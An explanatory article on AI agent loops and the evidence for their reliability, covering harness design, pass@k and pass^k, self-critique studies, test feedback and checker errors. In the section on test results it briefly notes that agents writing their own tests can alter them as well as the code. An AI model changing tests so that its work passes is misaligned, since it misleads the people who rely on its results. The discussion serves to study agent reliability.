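# Agentic language-model loops and the evidence for their reliability

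## What an agentic loop is and what reliability means

An agentic loop is a program that calls a language model repeatedly on one task. On each pass, the model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. Ordinary software runs the action and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop continues until the task ends or it reaches a limit. Developers usually call a language model running in such a loop an AI agent. Programmers use agents to find and fix bugs, and companies use them to handle customer requests such as refunds and flight changes. The pattern dates to about 2022, when *ReAct* combined written reasoning with actions in a single model. The open-source program AutoGPT popularized it the following year.

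A programmer can write the loop in a dozen lines of code. Its reliability is harder to establish, partly because people confuse three questions: whether an agent can do a task, how often it succeeds, and whether anyone can tell when it has failed. An agent that repairs a fault in three runs out of four is capable of the repair, but a company that runs it unattended will still ship a broken program one time in four, and may learn of the failure from customers.

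### One call to a language model

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which continuation it produces and hold whatever it retains from its training data. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens when someone sends a prompt to the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary and typically stand for a short word or a piece of one. The model then produces new tokens, and software converts them back into text.

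The model generates those new tokens one at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the computation runs again with that token added. The pick usually involves chance, which causes much of the trouble with reliability. The same prompt can produce a working program on the first call and a broken one on the second.

Only the weights, the prompt and chance affect the model's reply. If a developer pastes a faulty function into a prompt and asks for a repair, the model may well produce a good one, but it can't open the other file the function depends on or run the repaired code. If the repair is wrong, the model receives no error message, because the call ended with the last token of the reply. The reply may include the sentence "this now passes all tests", but the model generated that sentence the same way it generated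 the code, without any test results. If the developer asks about this morning's flight prices, the model likewise can only continue the text plausibly.

Each call also has a size limit, the context window, which covers the prompt and the reply together. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a limit of 1 million tokens for current Claude models, roughly the length of several long novels.

### The loop step by step

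The harness is the software that gets around these limits, and together with the model it makes up the agent. It adds to the prompt a description of some tools and of the format for requesting them. A tool call is such a request, which the model writes as structured text. In one of Bolin's examples, the model names a tool called `shell` and gives it the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the next prompt. The result of a tool call is an observation, which might be a file, a web page, an error message or a customer's reply. UT Austin's 2026 course slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, describe three layers. The model chooses the next step, the harness checks it against the permissions and passes it on, and the operating system or an outside service carries it out.

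In outline, the harness runs this program:

```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
turns = 0
repeat:
    prompt = build_prompt(history)
    reply  = call_model(prompt)
    append reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call:
        stop and return reply
    for each tool call in reply:
        if permitted:  observation = run(tool call)
        else:          observation = "permission denied"
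        append observation to history
    turns = turns + 1
    if turns or cost has reached its limit:
        stop and report the limit
    if history nearly fills the context window:
        replace older parts of history with a summary
```

The loop must resend everything each time it builds the prompt, because the model keeps no record of earlier calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that developers must, by default, send the full conversation with every request.

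The loop also has a stopping rule, which normally ends it when the model replies without calling a tool. GitHub, the code-hosting company, describes the harness of its command-line agent as "purely mechanical" and says the model decides when to stop. The harness always sends one signal when the loop ends, and sends a second, marking the task as complete, only if the model explicitly declares it complete. Neither signal is evidence that the work is correct. Developers usually also cap turns or spending, since a vague request such as "improve this codebase" has no natural end.

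Anthropic's documentation for its agent software traces a short run on the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where `auth.ts` is a file of program code. With a failed first repair added to that trace, and with round token counts chosen for illustration, the run goes like this:

| Call | Prompt length | What the model outputs | What the harness adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | a tool call to run the tests | test output: three failures |
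| 2 | 5,700 | tool calls to read `auth.ts` and its test file | the text of both files |
| 3 | 9,800 | tool calls to edit `auth.ts` and rerun the tests | test output: one failure left |
| 4 | 10,500 | tool calls to edit `auth.ts` again and rerun the tests | test output: all three pass |
| 5 | 11,000 | a message that the tests now pass, with no tool call | nothing; the loop stops |

Unlike the third prompt, the fourth includes the output of the test that the first repair did not fix. This added information is the whole advantage of the loop over a single call. The disadvantage is that each prompt repeats what came before, so although the last prompt is 11,000 tokens long, the five prompts add up to 42,000. Bolin points out that the total grows with the square of the conversation's length, and that providers reduce the effect by storing the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt.

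None of the five calls alters the weights. Everything the agent "learns" during the run is text in its context window, and a new run that starts from the original request has none of it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates this with an imagined coding assistant that repeats a mistake after a hundred corrections. Harnesses can work around this by saving notes and adding them to later prompts, which makes the agent seem to remember earlier runs. Anthropic's harness, for instance, puts the contents of a project file called `CLAUDE.md` into every request.

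When the history nears the context window's limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. It also reports that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, well before compaction occurs.

The trajectory of a run is the full sequence of actions and observations, which can be inspected afterward. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome. A trajectory may end with the message "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

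An agent combines a model and a harness, so a test score measures the two together. In an experiment reported in UT Austin's slides, the software company LangChain reworked the harness but kept the same model. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. A claim that a model solves two thirds of a benchmark is therefore incomplete unless it names the harness.

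### Chatbots, workflows and long reasoning

People use the word "agent" loosely enough to cause confusion. The programmer Simon Willison, in a note also titled *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use it assume everyone else shares their definition. Considering how three other arrangements would handle the same failing tests helps clarify the term.

A developer using a plain chatbot pastes in the code and the error message, copies the suggested repair into the file, runs the tests and pastes the new error back. Text accumulates in the context window as it does in an agentic loop, and the second repair may improve on the first for the same reason. But with the chatbot, a person supplies each new input and sees every result before anything else happens. Having a harness do the copying and running saves that person work, but it also removes their check on each result.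 Today's chatbots often search the web or run code several times before they answer a single message, so they run an agentic loop inside the conversation.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, 2024) defines workflows as systems that follow predefined code paths, and agents as systems in which the model directs its own process. In one of its workflow examples, one model call writes marketing copy and the next translates it. A workflow for the failing tests might run them, send the output to a model, apply the patch it returns, run the tests again and email the result. It would follow the same steps even if the tests were failing because of a missing software package, which no patch to `auth.ts` could supply. An agent could look for the package, but it could also do something nobody wanted. Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks where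 predictability matters, and agents for tasks where the number of steps can't be known in advance. They warn that agents bring higher costs and compounding errors.

Long reasoning is most easily confused with a loop because both can take many minutes. Current models can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and in doing so can catch an arithmetic error or a case they first overlooked. But reasoning adds no new observations, so a model can reason at length about why a test fails and produce a plausible explanation of a fault that isn't in the file. Most agents now combine the two, with the model reasoning within each call and the harness supplying new observations between calls.

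### Capability, reliability and what an average hides

Capability is whether an agent can do a task, while reliability is how dependably it does so. Two measures with confusingly similar names distinguish capability from reliability.

The older one, pass@k (read "pass at k"), is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test an early version of Codex that wrote short programs in a single call. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 70.2% of them at least once. The paper gives three sample problems on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even at 0.005, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 39%.

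That makes pass@k a generous measure, and a fair one when something can identify a correct attempt. Chen and colleagues found that an improved version of the model solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour) selected one of 100 attempts. When the researchers instead chose the attempt to which it assigned the highest average probability per token, the model solved 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on having the tests.

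A customer whose flight the agent has just cancelled by mistake gets no benefit from the 99 other attempts. For work of this kind Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for a single task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

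At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal p. At p = 0.75 and k = 3, pass@k is 98% and pass^k is 42%, so the same agent looks nearly perfect or rather poor depending on which figure a developer reports. Some benchmarks now report both, including *T1-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that use tools in conversation.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers run each task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes (for pass^k) or at least one success (for pass@k). If an agent succeeds in three runs out of four and k is 2, the four runs form six pairs. Three pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. All six contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%. In general, the estimate of pass^k for one task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Putting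 the observed rate c/n into the formulas above gives estimates that are, on average, a little too high for pass^k and too low for pass@k.

A benchmark's plain success rate is an average over its tasks, so it does not show how success varies from task to task. For example, an agent that solves each of two tasks 90% of the time has the same average as one that always solves the first and solves the second 80% of the time.

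| k | pass^k, both tasks at 90% | pass^k, one task at 100% and one at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 82% |
| 4 | 66% | 70% |
| 8 | 43% | 58% |
| 16 | 19% | 51% |

The left-hand column falls towards zero. The right-hand column levels off at 50%, because one of the two tasks never fails. A manager could give that task to the agent and keep a person on the other. The work can't be divided this way for the agent with two 90% tasks, because it sometimes fails at both. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute mostly reports average pass rates, but acknowledges that on their own they can "flatten important nuances".

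Real results fall between these patterns. On the shop-assistant tasks in τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded about 61% of the time, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had succeeded 61% of the time on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved a fair number of the tasks almost every time and failed often on the rest.

The pass^k measure describes repeated attempts at the same task, so it does not show how likely an agent is to get through a working day of different tasks. If the two agents in the table each face four tasks of each kind, the chance of a day without failures is 43% for the even agent and 41% for the uneven one, so the uneven agent's apparent advantage disappears. The measure is also affected by any weakness in the checker, the procedure that accepts or rejects each result. τ-bench compares the final state of a database with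 the correct one and checks the agent's messages for required facts. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass after issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm, even though the shop's rules require it to ask.

### Four questions about reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only part of what an engineer would mean by reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew four questions from how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial process control treat reliability. They ask whether an agent repeats its results, whether it withstands small changes, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how serious the harm is when it does fail.

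Rabanser and colleagues use "consistency" to mean how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task, including its steps and costs as well as whether it succeeds. An agent may reach the right refund by different steps each time, which complicates auditing. Its costs may also vary from run to run, which makes budgeting harder. They grant that varied steps can be harmless, or even welcome, in open-ended creative work.

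An agent's working conditions can change in small ways. A tool may time out, a database may return its columns in a new order or write its dates differently, or a customer may say "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Repeated runs in τ-bench keep the request and the starting database the same, and only the wording that the models produce along the way varies, so a good pass^k there leaves most of these changes untested. Rabanser and colleagues call resistance to such changes robustness, and measure it by comparing an agent's success rate with and without them.

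The question about recognising failure, which they label predictability, has two parts, and an agent can do well on one but not the other. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. An agent that states 80% confidence for every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. For that, the stated confidence has to be higher on the successes than on the failures. An agent with this property can be valuable even if it fails fairly often, because a person can review the fifth of its work with the lowest confidence and accept the rest.

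Harm should be measured separately because some failures do much more damage than others. A badly sorted list and a deleted customer database each count as one failed run. Rabanser and colleagues record how often an agent breaks a constraint, such as a ban on destructive operations, and how severe the breach is. They leave these measures out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, 99 harmless runs would hide one catastrophe. As a comparison, they cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A benchmark of a few hundred runs cannot show that an agent comes close to such a rate. A tester needs about 3,000 runs in a row without a failure just to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a thousand runs.

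Testers, companies and users have gathered several kinds of evidence about reliability, each with different uses. Repeated runs of one task measure consistency directly, but on tasks that someone has made tidy enough for a machine to score. Benchmarks that order tasks by how long they take a skilled person show how success falls as the work gets longer. Both depend on an automatic checker, so someone has to examine the work that passed to find out how much of it was right. A public demonstration, such as a long unattended run that ends in a working program, shows that an agent can do the task, but usually doesn't show how many other attempts failed. Records from everyday work cover real tasks, but workers choose which tasks to hand over and often step in halfway, so a success rate drawn from these records partly measures the workers. Accident reports show how bad a failure can be and sometimes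 how it happened, but they rarely include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, which is needed to calculate a rate.

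## Experiments on which feedback improves the results

Each pass through an agentic loop adds an observation to the prompt, which takes time and money. To measure how much an observation helps, researchers run the same model on the same tasks with and without one part of the loop. Early experiments made self-critique, the model's judgment of its own work, look more useful than it was. Newer ones have raised doubts about whether letting agents run tests helps, even though test results seem like the most obviously useful feedback.

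### Reasoning, acting and both

*ReAct* tested Google's PaLM-540B without changing its weights. The researchers wrote a few solved examples for the prompt, in which thoughts alternated with actions and observations. To create the other conditions, they deleted either the actions and observations from the examples, so that the model only reasoned, or the thoughts, so that it only acted.

Two of the four tasks relied on Wikipedia. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from two or more articles, and in Fever the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim. The search tool was deliberately crude. It could fetch the first five sentences of an article or find the next sentence containing a given phrase. The other two tasks were ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. These two have no reasoning-only score because a model has to act to play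 the game or buy anything.

| Task | Reasoning only | Acting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% |
| Fever | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld (best of six prompts) | – | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop | – | 30.1% | 40.0% |

The full loop did slightly worse on HotpotQA than reasoning from memory. The researchers read 200 runs to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and none when it could search. But 47% of the loop's failures were reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful.

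*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the larger gains on ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the solved examples and the test tasks, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, affected the results. This is a good reason to distrust the exact scores from 2022, but it matters less for current agents, which seldom need solved examples in the prompt.

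### The dispute over self-correction

In 2023 two papers had models comment on their own work between attempts. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had the model write a short diagnosis after each failure, which the harness added to the prompt for the next attempt. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91%. The model also wrote its own unit tests, and an experiment on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust separated the effect of the tests from that of the diagnosis:

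| | No diagnosis | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60% | 52% |
| Tests | 60% | 68% |

The gain from 60% to 68% is only four problems out of 50. Without test results, the score dropped to 52%, because the model couldn't tell when a program was already right and kept editing, which broke some that worked. The method didn't improve results on WebShop, so the researchers stopped after four rounds.

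*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used no outside feedback. A single model wrote a draft, then criticised and revised it up to four times. GPT-4's preference score for conversational replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but its score on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. It is apparently easier for a model to recognise a dull reply than a faulty calculation. When ChatGPT reviewed its own mathematics, it responded "everything looks good" for 94% of the answers.

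Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, replied that some of the reported gains in reasoning came from hidden access to the right answer. In the earlier experiments, the harness compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. The model therefore never got the chance to spoil a right answer, and any change it made to a wrong one could only help. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 both ways:

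| | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised once, no outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% |
| CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% |

The hidden signal would raise accuracy even if the retries were random guesses. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so two random guesses among the four left after a wrong answer would fix half of the errors and raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%. The HotpotQA experiment by Shinn and colleagues had the same advantage. They describe the model as correcting its mistakes without access to the right answer. The prompt did not contain that answer, but their harness graded every attempt against it and retried only the failures.

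Huang and colleagues found two further ways to overstate the benefit of self-correction. A study can ignore the number of responses a method uses. When copies of a model debated each problem, they scored 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, whereas a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. A study can also start from a poor prompt. In one task from Madaan and colleagues, the model had to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, and revision raised its score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements clearly in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

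### Self-critique in newer models

The models in that dispute are now three years old. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, repeated the basic experiment with 29 newer models whose weights are public, and set out the arithmetic behind the mixed results:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Revision raises accuracy only if a < r / (r + h), where a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. But 89% of its first answers were right, so revision corrected 122 answers and spoiled 159. At those rates, revision helps only if the first answers are less than about 87% accurate.

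This is why a stronger model may gain less from self-critique even if it is a better critic. In Zhang's tests, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ and 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Some models with low initial accuracy improved a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17% to 43% on GSM8K, although such a low initial score suggests a poor starting prompt, a problem Huang and colleagues had warned about.

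Whether self-correction helps also depends on the type of task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models and found large gains on SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and hardly any right answers turned wrong. A SAT solution is hard to find but can be checked by substituting the values into the formula. Everything needed for that check is in the prompt, so self-critique can do the job of an outside checker. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of all its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong. These questions may depend on facts the model doesn't know, such as a fact of biology, which it can't learn by rereading its answer.

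Reasoning models do much of their revision before they reply. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answers in the reasoning of eight such models with their final answers, and concluded that accuracy depends mainly on the first candidate. The models also rechecked themselves more on easy problems than on hard ones, where rechecking would be more useful.

Training can improve a model's ability to correct itself. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a model trained on pairs of attempts, with no outside information between them. Training reduced the share of right answers it spoiled when revising from 15.8% to 1.4%. The model also corrected more of its wrong answers, and a second attempt now added 4.4 points on a set of competition mathematics problems. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a model asked to write a proof and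 then grade it tended to grade it as correct, regardless of a separate verifier's assessment. The researchers then rewarded accurate grades as well as good proofs. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to check solutions also improved the solutions they produced. Models can evidently learn self-critique, but a developer shouldn't count on getting it just by adding "check your work" to a prompt.

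### A second model as critic

A second model can help because it makes different mistakes, though it also brings no new facts unless it has tools of its own. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B detected flaws in another model's faulty reasoning 44.1% of the time, but in its own only 17.3%. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports the same bias towards a model's own output in six models that checked answers about medical images. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, the odds that it would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced that answer itself. A developer who wants a critic should therefore pick a different model instead of a second copy.

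The critic also has to be good at the subject. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in olympiad solutions by three leading models. The researchers then asked 29 models to mark the same steps, and averaged each critic's accuracy on the right steps with its accuracy on the wrong ones, so that approving everything would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 87% and GPT-4.1 scored 56%. The weak critics marked nearly every step as correct. Newer models presumably do better, but a critic that approves nearly everything can end the loop before errors are fixed.

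### Search results and replies from users

Search results add facts that the model may lack, so whether they help depends on how much it already knows. *ReAct* tested this by sampling 21 answers from reasoning alone and letting the model search only if no answer won at least half of the votes. On Fever this raised accuracy to 64.6%, compared with 60.9% for searching every time and 60.4% for voting alone, which suggests that disagreement among a model's own answers is a simple sign that it needs to look something up. On HotpotQA the best method was to search first and fall back on the vote when the loop ran out of steps, which reached 35.1%.

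A user's reply can supply information that the agent could not find by searching, such as which of two bookings to cancel or whether a fee is acceptable. In τ-bench, described above, the simulated customer holds details that the agent has to ask for. Many of these tasks would be impossible without the replies, so benchmarks of this kind show that the information is necessary, but they do not measure how much a typical reply improves a result. Other replies, such as "are you sure?", add pressure but no information. Zhang found that more forceful instructions to change an answer changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

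### Test results

The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of feedback that an agent can get from running a program: compiler errors, which identify faults in the program's form; test results, which show whether it behaved as expected; and crash reports, which include an input that made it crash. All of this feedback comes from outside the model, so one would expect it to help a great deal.

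Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, tested whether running tests helps coding agents fix bugs. They used 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source Python projects, and ran three agents both with unlimited use of tests and with instructions not to run any. In the second condition they also left out the software that the projects depend on, so an agent that ran tests anyway would learn nothing from them. Agents could still search and read the code. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 64% of the bugs with tests and 63% without, and used 56% fewer tokens without them. For the two commercial agents together, the difference in the share of bugs fixed was 1.25 percentage points and not statistically significant.

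This doesn't mean that agents can do without feedback, since reading a file also gives them feedback. The models may also have seen some of these public bugs in training. Lin and colleagues tried to rule this out with an older open model, which fixed 10% of the bugs either way, but a model that fails so often may be unable to use test results. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the tests that the agents chose to run, so the agents had received feedback, but from tests that missed the fault.

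A strong model may also be able to predict what a test will report. *Code as Agent Harness* cites one system in which a model works through short programs line by line and predicts their test results with over 98% precision. In another system it cites, simulated testing did almost as well as a real compiler. A test result that the model could have predicted gives it little new information. On this view, tests should help most where the code is unfamiliar or its behaviour depends on something the model can't see, such as an installed package or a live database.

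A retry may succeed by luck, which makes it harder to measure whether feedback helped. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) controlled for this in tests of small coding models with up to eight retries per problem. Some retries started afresh from the original prompt, while others included the failed program with either the test output or only a notice that the program was wrong. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, eventually solved 75% of the problems by starting afresh and 69% with either kind of feedback, so the details in the test output added nothing. Models given their failed program produced a near copy of it in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh.

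If the comparison had been with no retries, the test output would have appeared to add 12 points. However, Verma's problems were short functions, and the penalty for seeing a failed attempt almost vanished for a model with 7 billion weights, whose first attempts were better. Larger models may well get more from an error message. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared kinds of feedback for Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. The model solved 14 when it saw test results and 13 when it saw only a critique. A difference of one task in a single run is no evidence that either kind of feedback is better, but the version with test results used less than half as many tokens.

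Agents that write their own tests face a further difficulty because they can change the tests as well as the program. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a system in which the tests are written independently and then frozen while the agent edits the code. Freezing the tests gives the agent a stable target but prevents it from correcting a bad test.

### Retrying with a checker

In all of Verma's conditions, retries stopped when a program passed the tests used for scoring. That amounts to a perfect checker, which provides much of the benefit of a loop. With a perfect checker, the share of tasks that end in a right answer is pass@k. For an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, five tries raise the success rate to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

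Now suppose that the checker also accepts 10% of wrong results. Each try has three possible outcomes:

- a right result, accepted: 0.30
- a wrong result, accepted: 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07
- a wrong result, rejected: 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

The loop tries again only when the checker rejects an answer. The chance that the checker accepts an answer within five tries is 1 − 0.63⁵, or 90%. Of the answers it accepts, 0.30 / 0.37, or 81%, are right. So 73% of tasks end with a right answer, 17% end with a wrong answer that the checker accepted, and 10% end with no accepted answer.

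| Tries allowed | Right, perfect checker | Right, imperfect checker | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% | 11% | 40% |
| 5 | 83% | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 19% | 1% |

More tries leave fewer tasks unsolved, but they can't raise the share of tasks answered correctly above 81%. They also hide failures from the user. After one try, the user knows that 63% of the tasks still need work. After ten, almost no tasks are flagged, but nearly a fifth have a wrong answer marked as right.

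On harder tasks, a larger share of the accepted results is wrong. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, the same checker accepts almost two wrong results for every right one. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but real agents tend to repeat their mistakes, and a test that misses a fault once will miss it again.

Shinn and colleagues found in 2023 that feedback from a model's own tests improved results when few wrong programs passed the tests, but not when more did. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and the loop raised the score by 11 points. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, 16.3% were wrong, and the loop scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% that GPT-4 reached in a single attempt.

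### The interface to the tools

The harness determines how tools present their results, and this can matter as much as which tools an agent has. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of commands designed for a language model, with a file viewer, a search tool and an editor that rejected changes containing syntax errors. On 300 bugs from SWE-bench, this agent solved 18.0%. With an ordinary command line the same model solved 11.0%, or 7.3% without a worked example in the prompt. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points uses the lower figure; the fairer comparison gives 7 points. The researchers then changed one feature at a time:

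| Change to the interface | Bugs solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Editor accepts syntax errors | 15.0% |
| No special editor | 10.3% |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| No special search tool | 15.7% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Prompt keeps all old observations in full | 15.0% |

Differences of two or three points represent fewer than ten bugs and could be partly chance. The larger differences have plausible explanations in the trajectories. When search showed matches one at a time, as many programs for people do, the agent tended to page through every match until it ran out of budget, and it did worse than with no search tool. Rejecting bad edits mattered because one failed edit was often followed by others. An edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failure.

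Models have become much better since then, but the harness still makes a difference. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) studied how GPT-5.6 agents failed on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and wrote rules for the harness to apply when it detected the same situations again. In one failure, an agent starts a server, confirms that it responds and finishes, but the server then shuts down with the agent's session. Under the rule for this failure, when the agent tries to stop, the harness prompts it to relaunch the server so that it keeps running after the session ends, and then to test it again.

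The experiment compared these rules with several kinds of generic advice, on 14 tasks with two attempts each:

| Instruction from the harness | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Specific rules | 61% |
| Generic review text at the same moments | 36% |
| Always verify the result | 39% |
| Reconsider the solution | 43% |

The generic instructions amount to self-critique, and they helped little even with a 2026 agent. The specific rules worked because they contained something the model had missed. The estimate of their advantage over generic review text is rough because there were so few tasks, with a 95% interval of 7 to 46 points. Agarwal and Jain work for a vendor, Failproof AI, and derived their rules from failures on the same benchmark, so the gain would probably be smaller on other tasks.

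### Written plans

Many harnesses prompt the model to plan before it acts. A plan, like self-critique, adds no information from outside the model, but it may help the model keep track of a long task. On ALFWorld, *ReAct* compared free-form thoughts, which often broke the goal into smaller ones, with thoughts limited to the current situation and what remained to be done. The free-form version scored 71% and the restricted one 53%.

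Later experiments suggest that a plan is useful mainly as a way to use feedback. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) tests agents that write and improve programs for graphics chips, with and without a separate planning step, and with and without feedback from earlier versions. Planning without feedback consistently made results worse, while planning with feedback improved them, particularly for models weaker at reasoning.

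In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) gave web-browsing agents plans written as subgoals, a narrative, pseudocode or a checklist. The agents' success on hard tasks depended on both the plan's format and which model had written it.

An agent may also write a good plan and then ignore it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that agents told to plan in a certain way often reacted to the latest observation instead. This can be the right choice, since an observation may show that the plan was wrong. When the models chose their own planning style, they did worse than with the best single style for every combination of benchmark and model. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knows the best style in advance, but it suggests that developers should test planning styles on their own tasks rather than leave the choice to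 the model.

### Training on whole trajectories

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, unlike prompts, interfaces and plans. A developer runs the agent many times on the same task, scores the outcome of each run, and adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the text it wrote in the higher-scoring runs.

Suppose two of eight attempts to fix a bug pass the tests. Scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 gives an average of 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each score, so each passing attempt counts for +0.75 and each failing one for −0.25. Every action in an attempt receives the same credit, including the pointless ones, because the score comes only at the end. Over thousands of tasks, habits that help, such as reading an error message before editing, appear more often in passing attempts and become more likely. If all eight attempts pass,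 or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need many tasks that the agent solves only some of the time.

*ReAct* used a simpler form of training in 2022, in which smaller models learned to imitate 3,000 trajectories that had ended in right answers. After this training, a model with 8 billion weights outperformed a model with 62 billion weights under every prompting method tested. This kind of imitation uses only the successes, whereas reinforcement learning also makes the model less likely to repeat its failures.

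Both methods need a score for every trajectory, which is why training favours tasks that software can check, such as code and mathematics with known answers. This preference probably contributes to agents' weaker performance on work that calls for judgment. A training run may need millions of scores. A test suite can score a program in seconds, whereas the mathematicians who worked for Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours to score 200 solutions. Some developers use a model as the checker instead. *DeepSeekMath-V2* trains one model to grade proofs, then uses its grades to train the model that writes them.

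Checker errors also affect training. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time and the checker accepts 10% of its wrong results, 19% of the rewarded trajectories are wrong, and training reinforces the behavior that produced them. Rewarding right answers may also affect how a model judges its own work. *FABSVer* (2026) notes that models trained on automatically checkable problems are often overconfident about their outputs, and describes methods that train solving and checking together.

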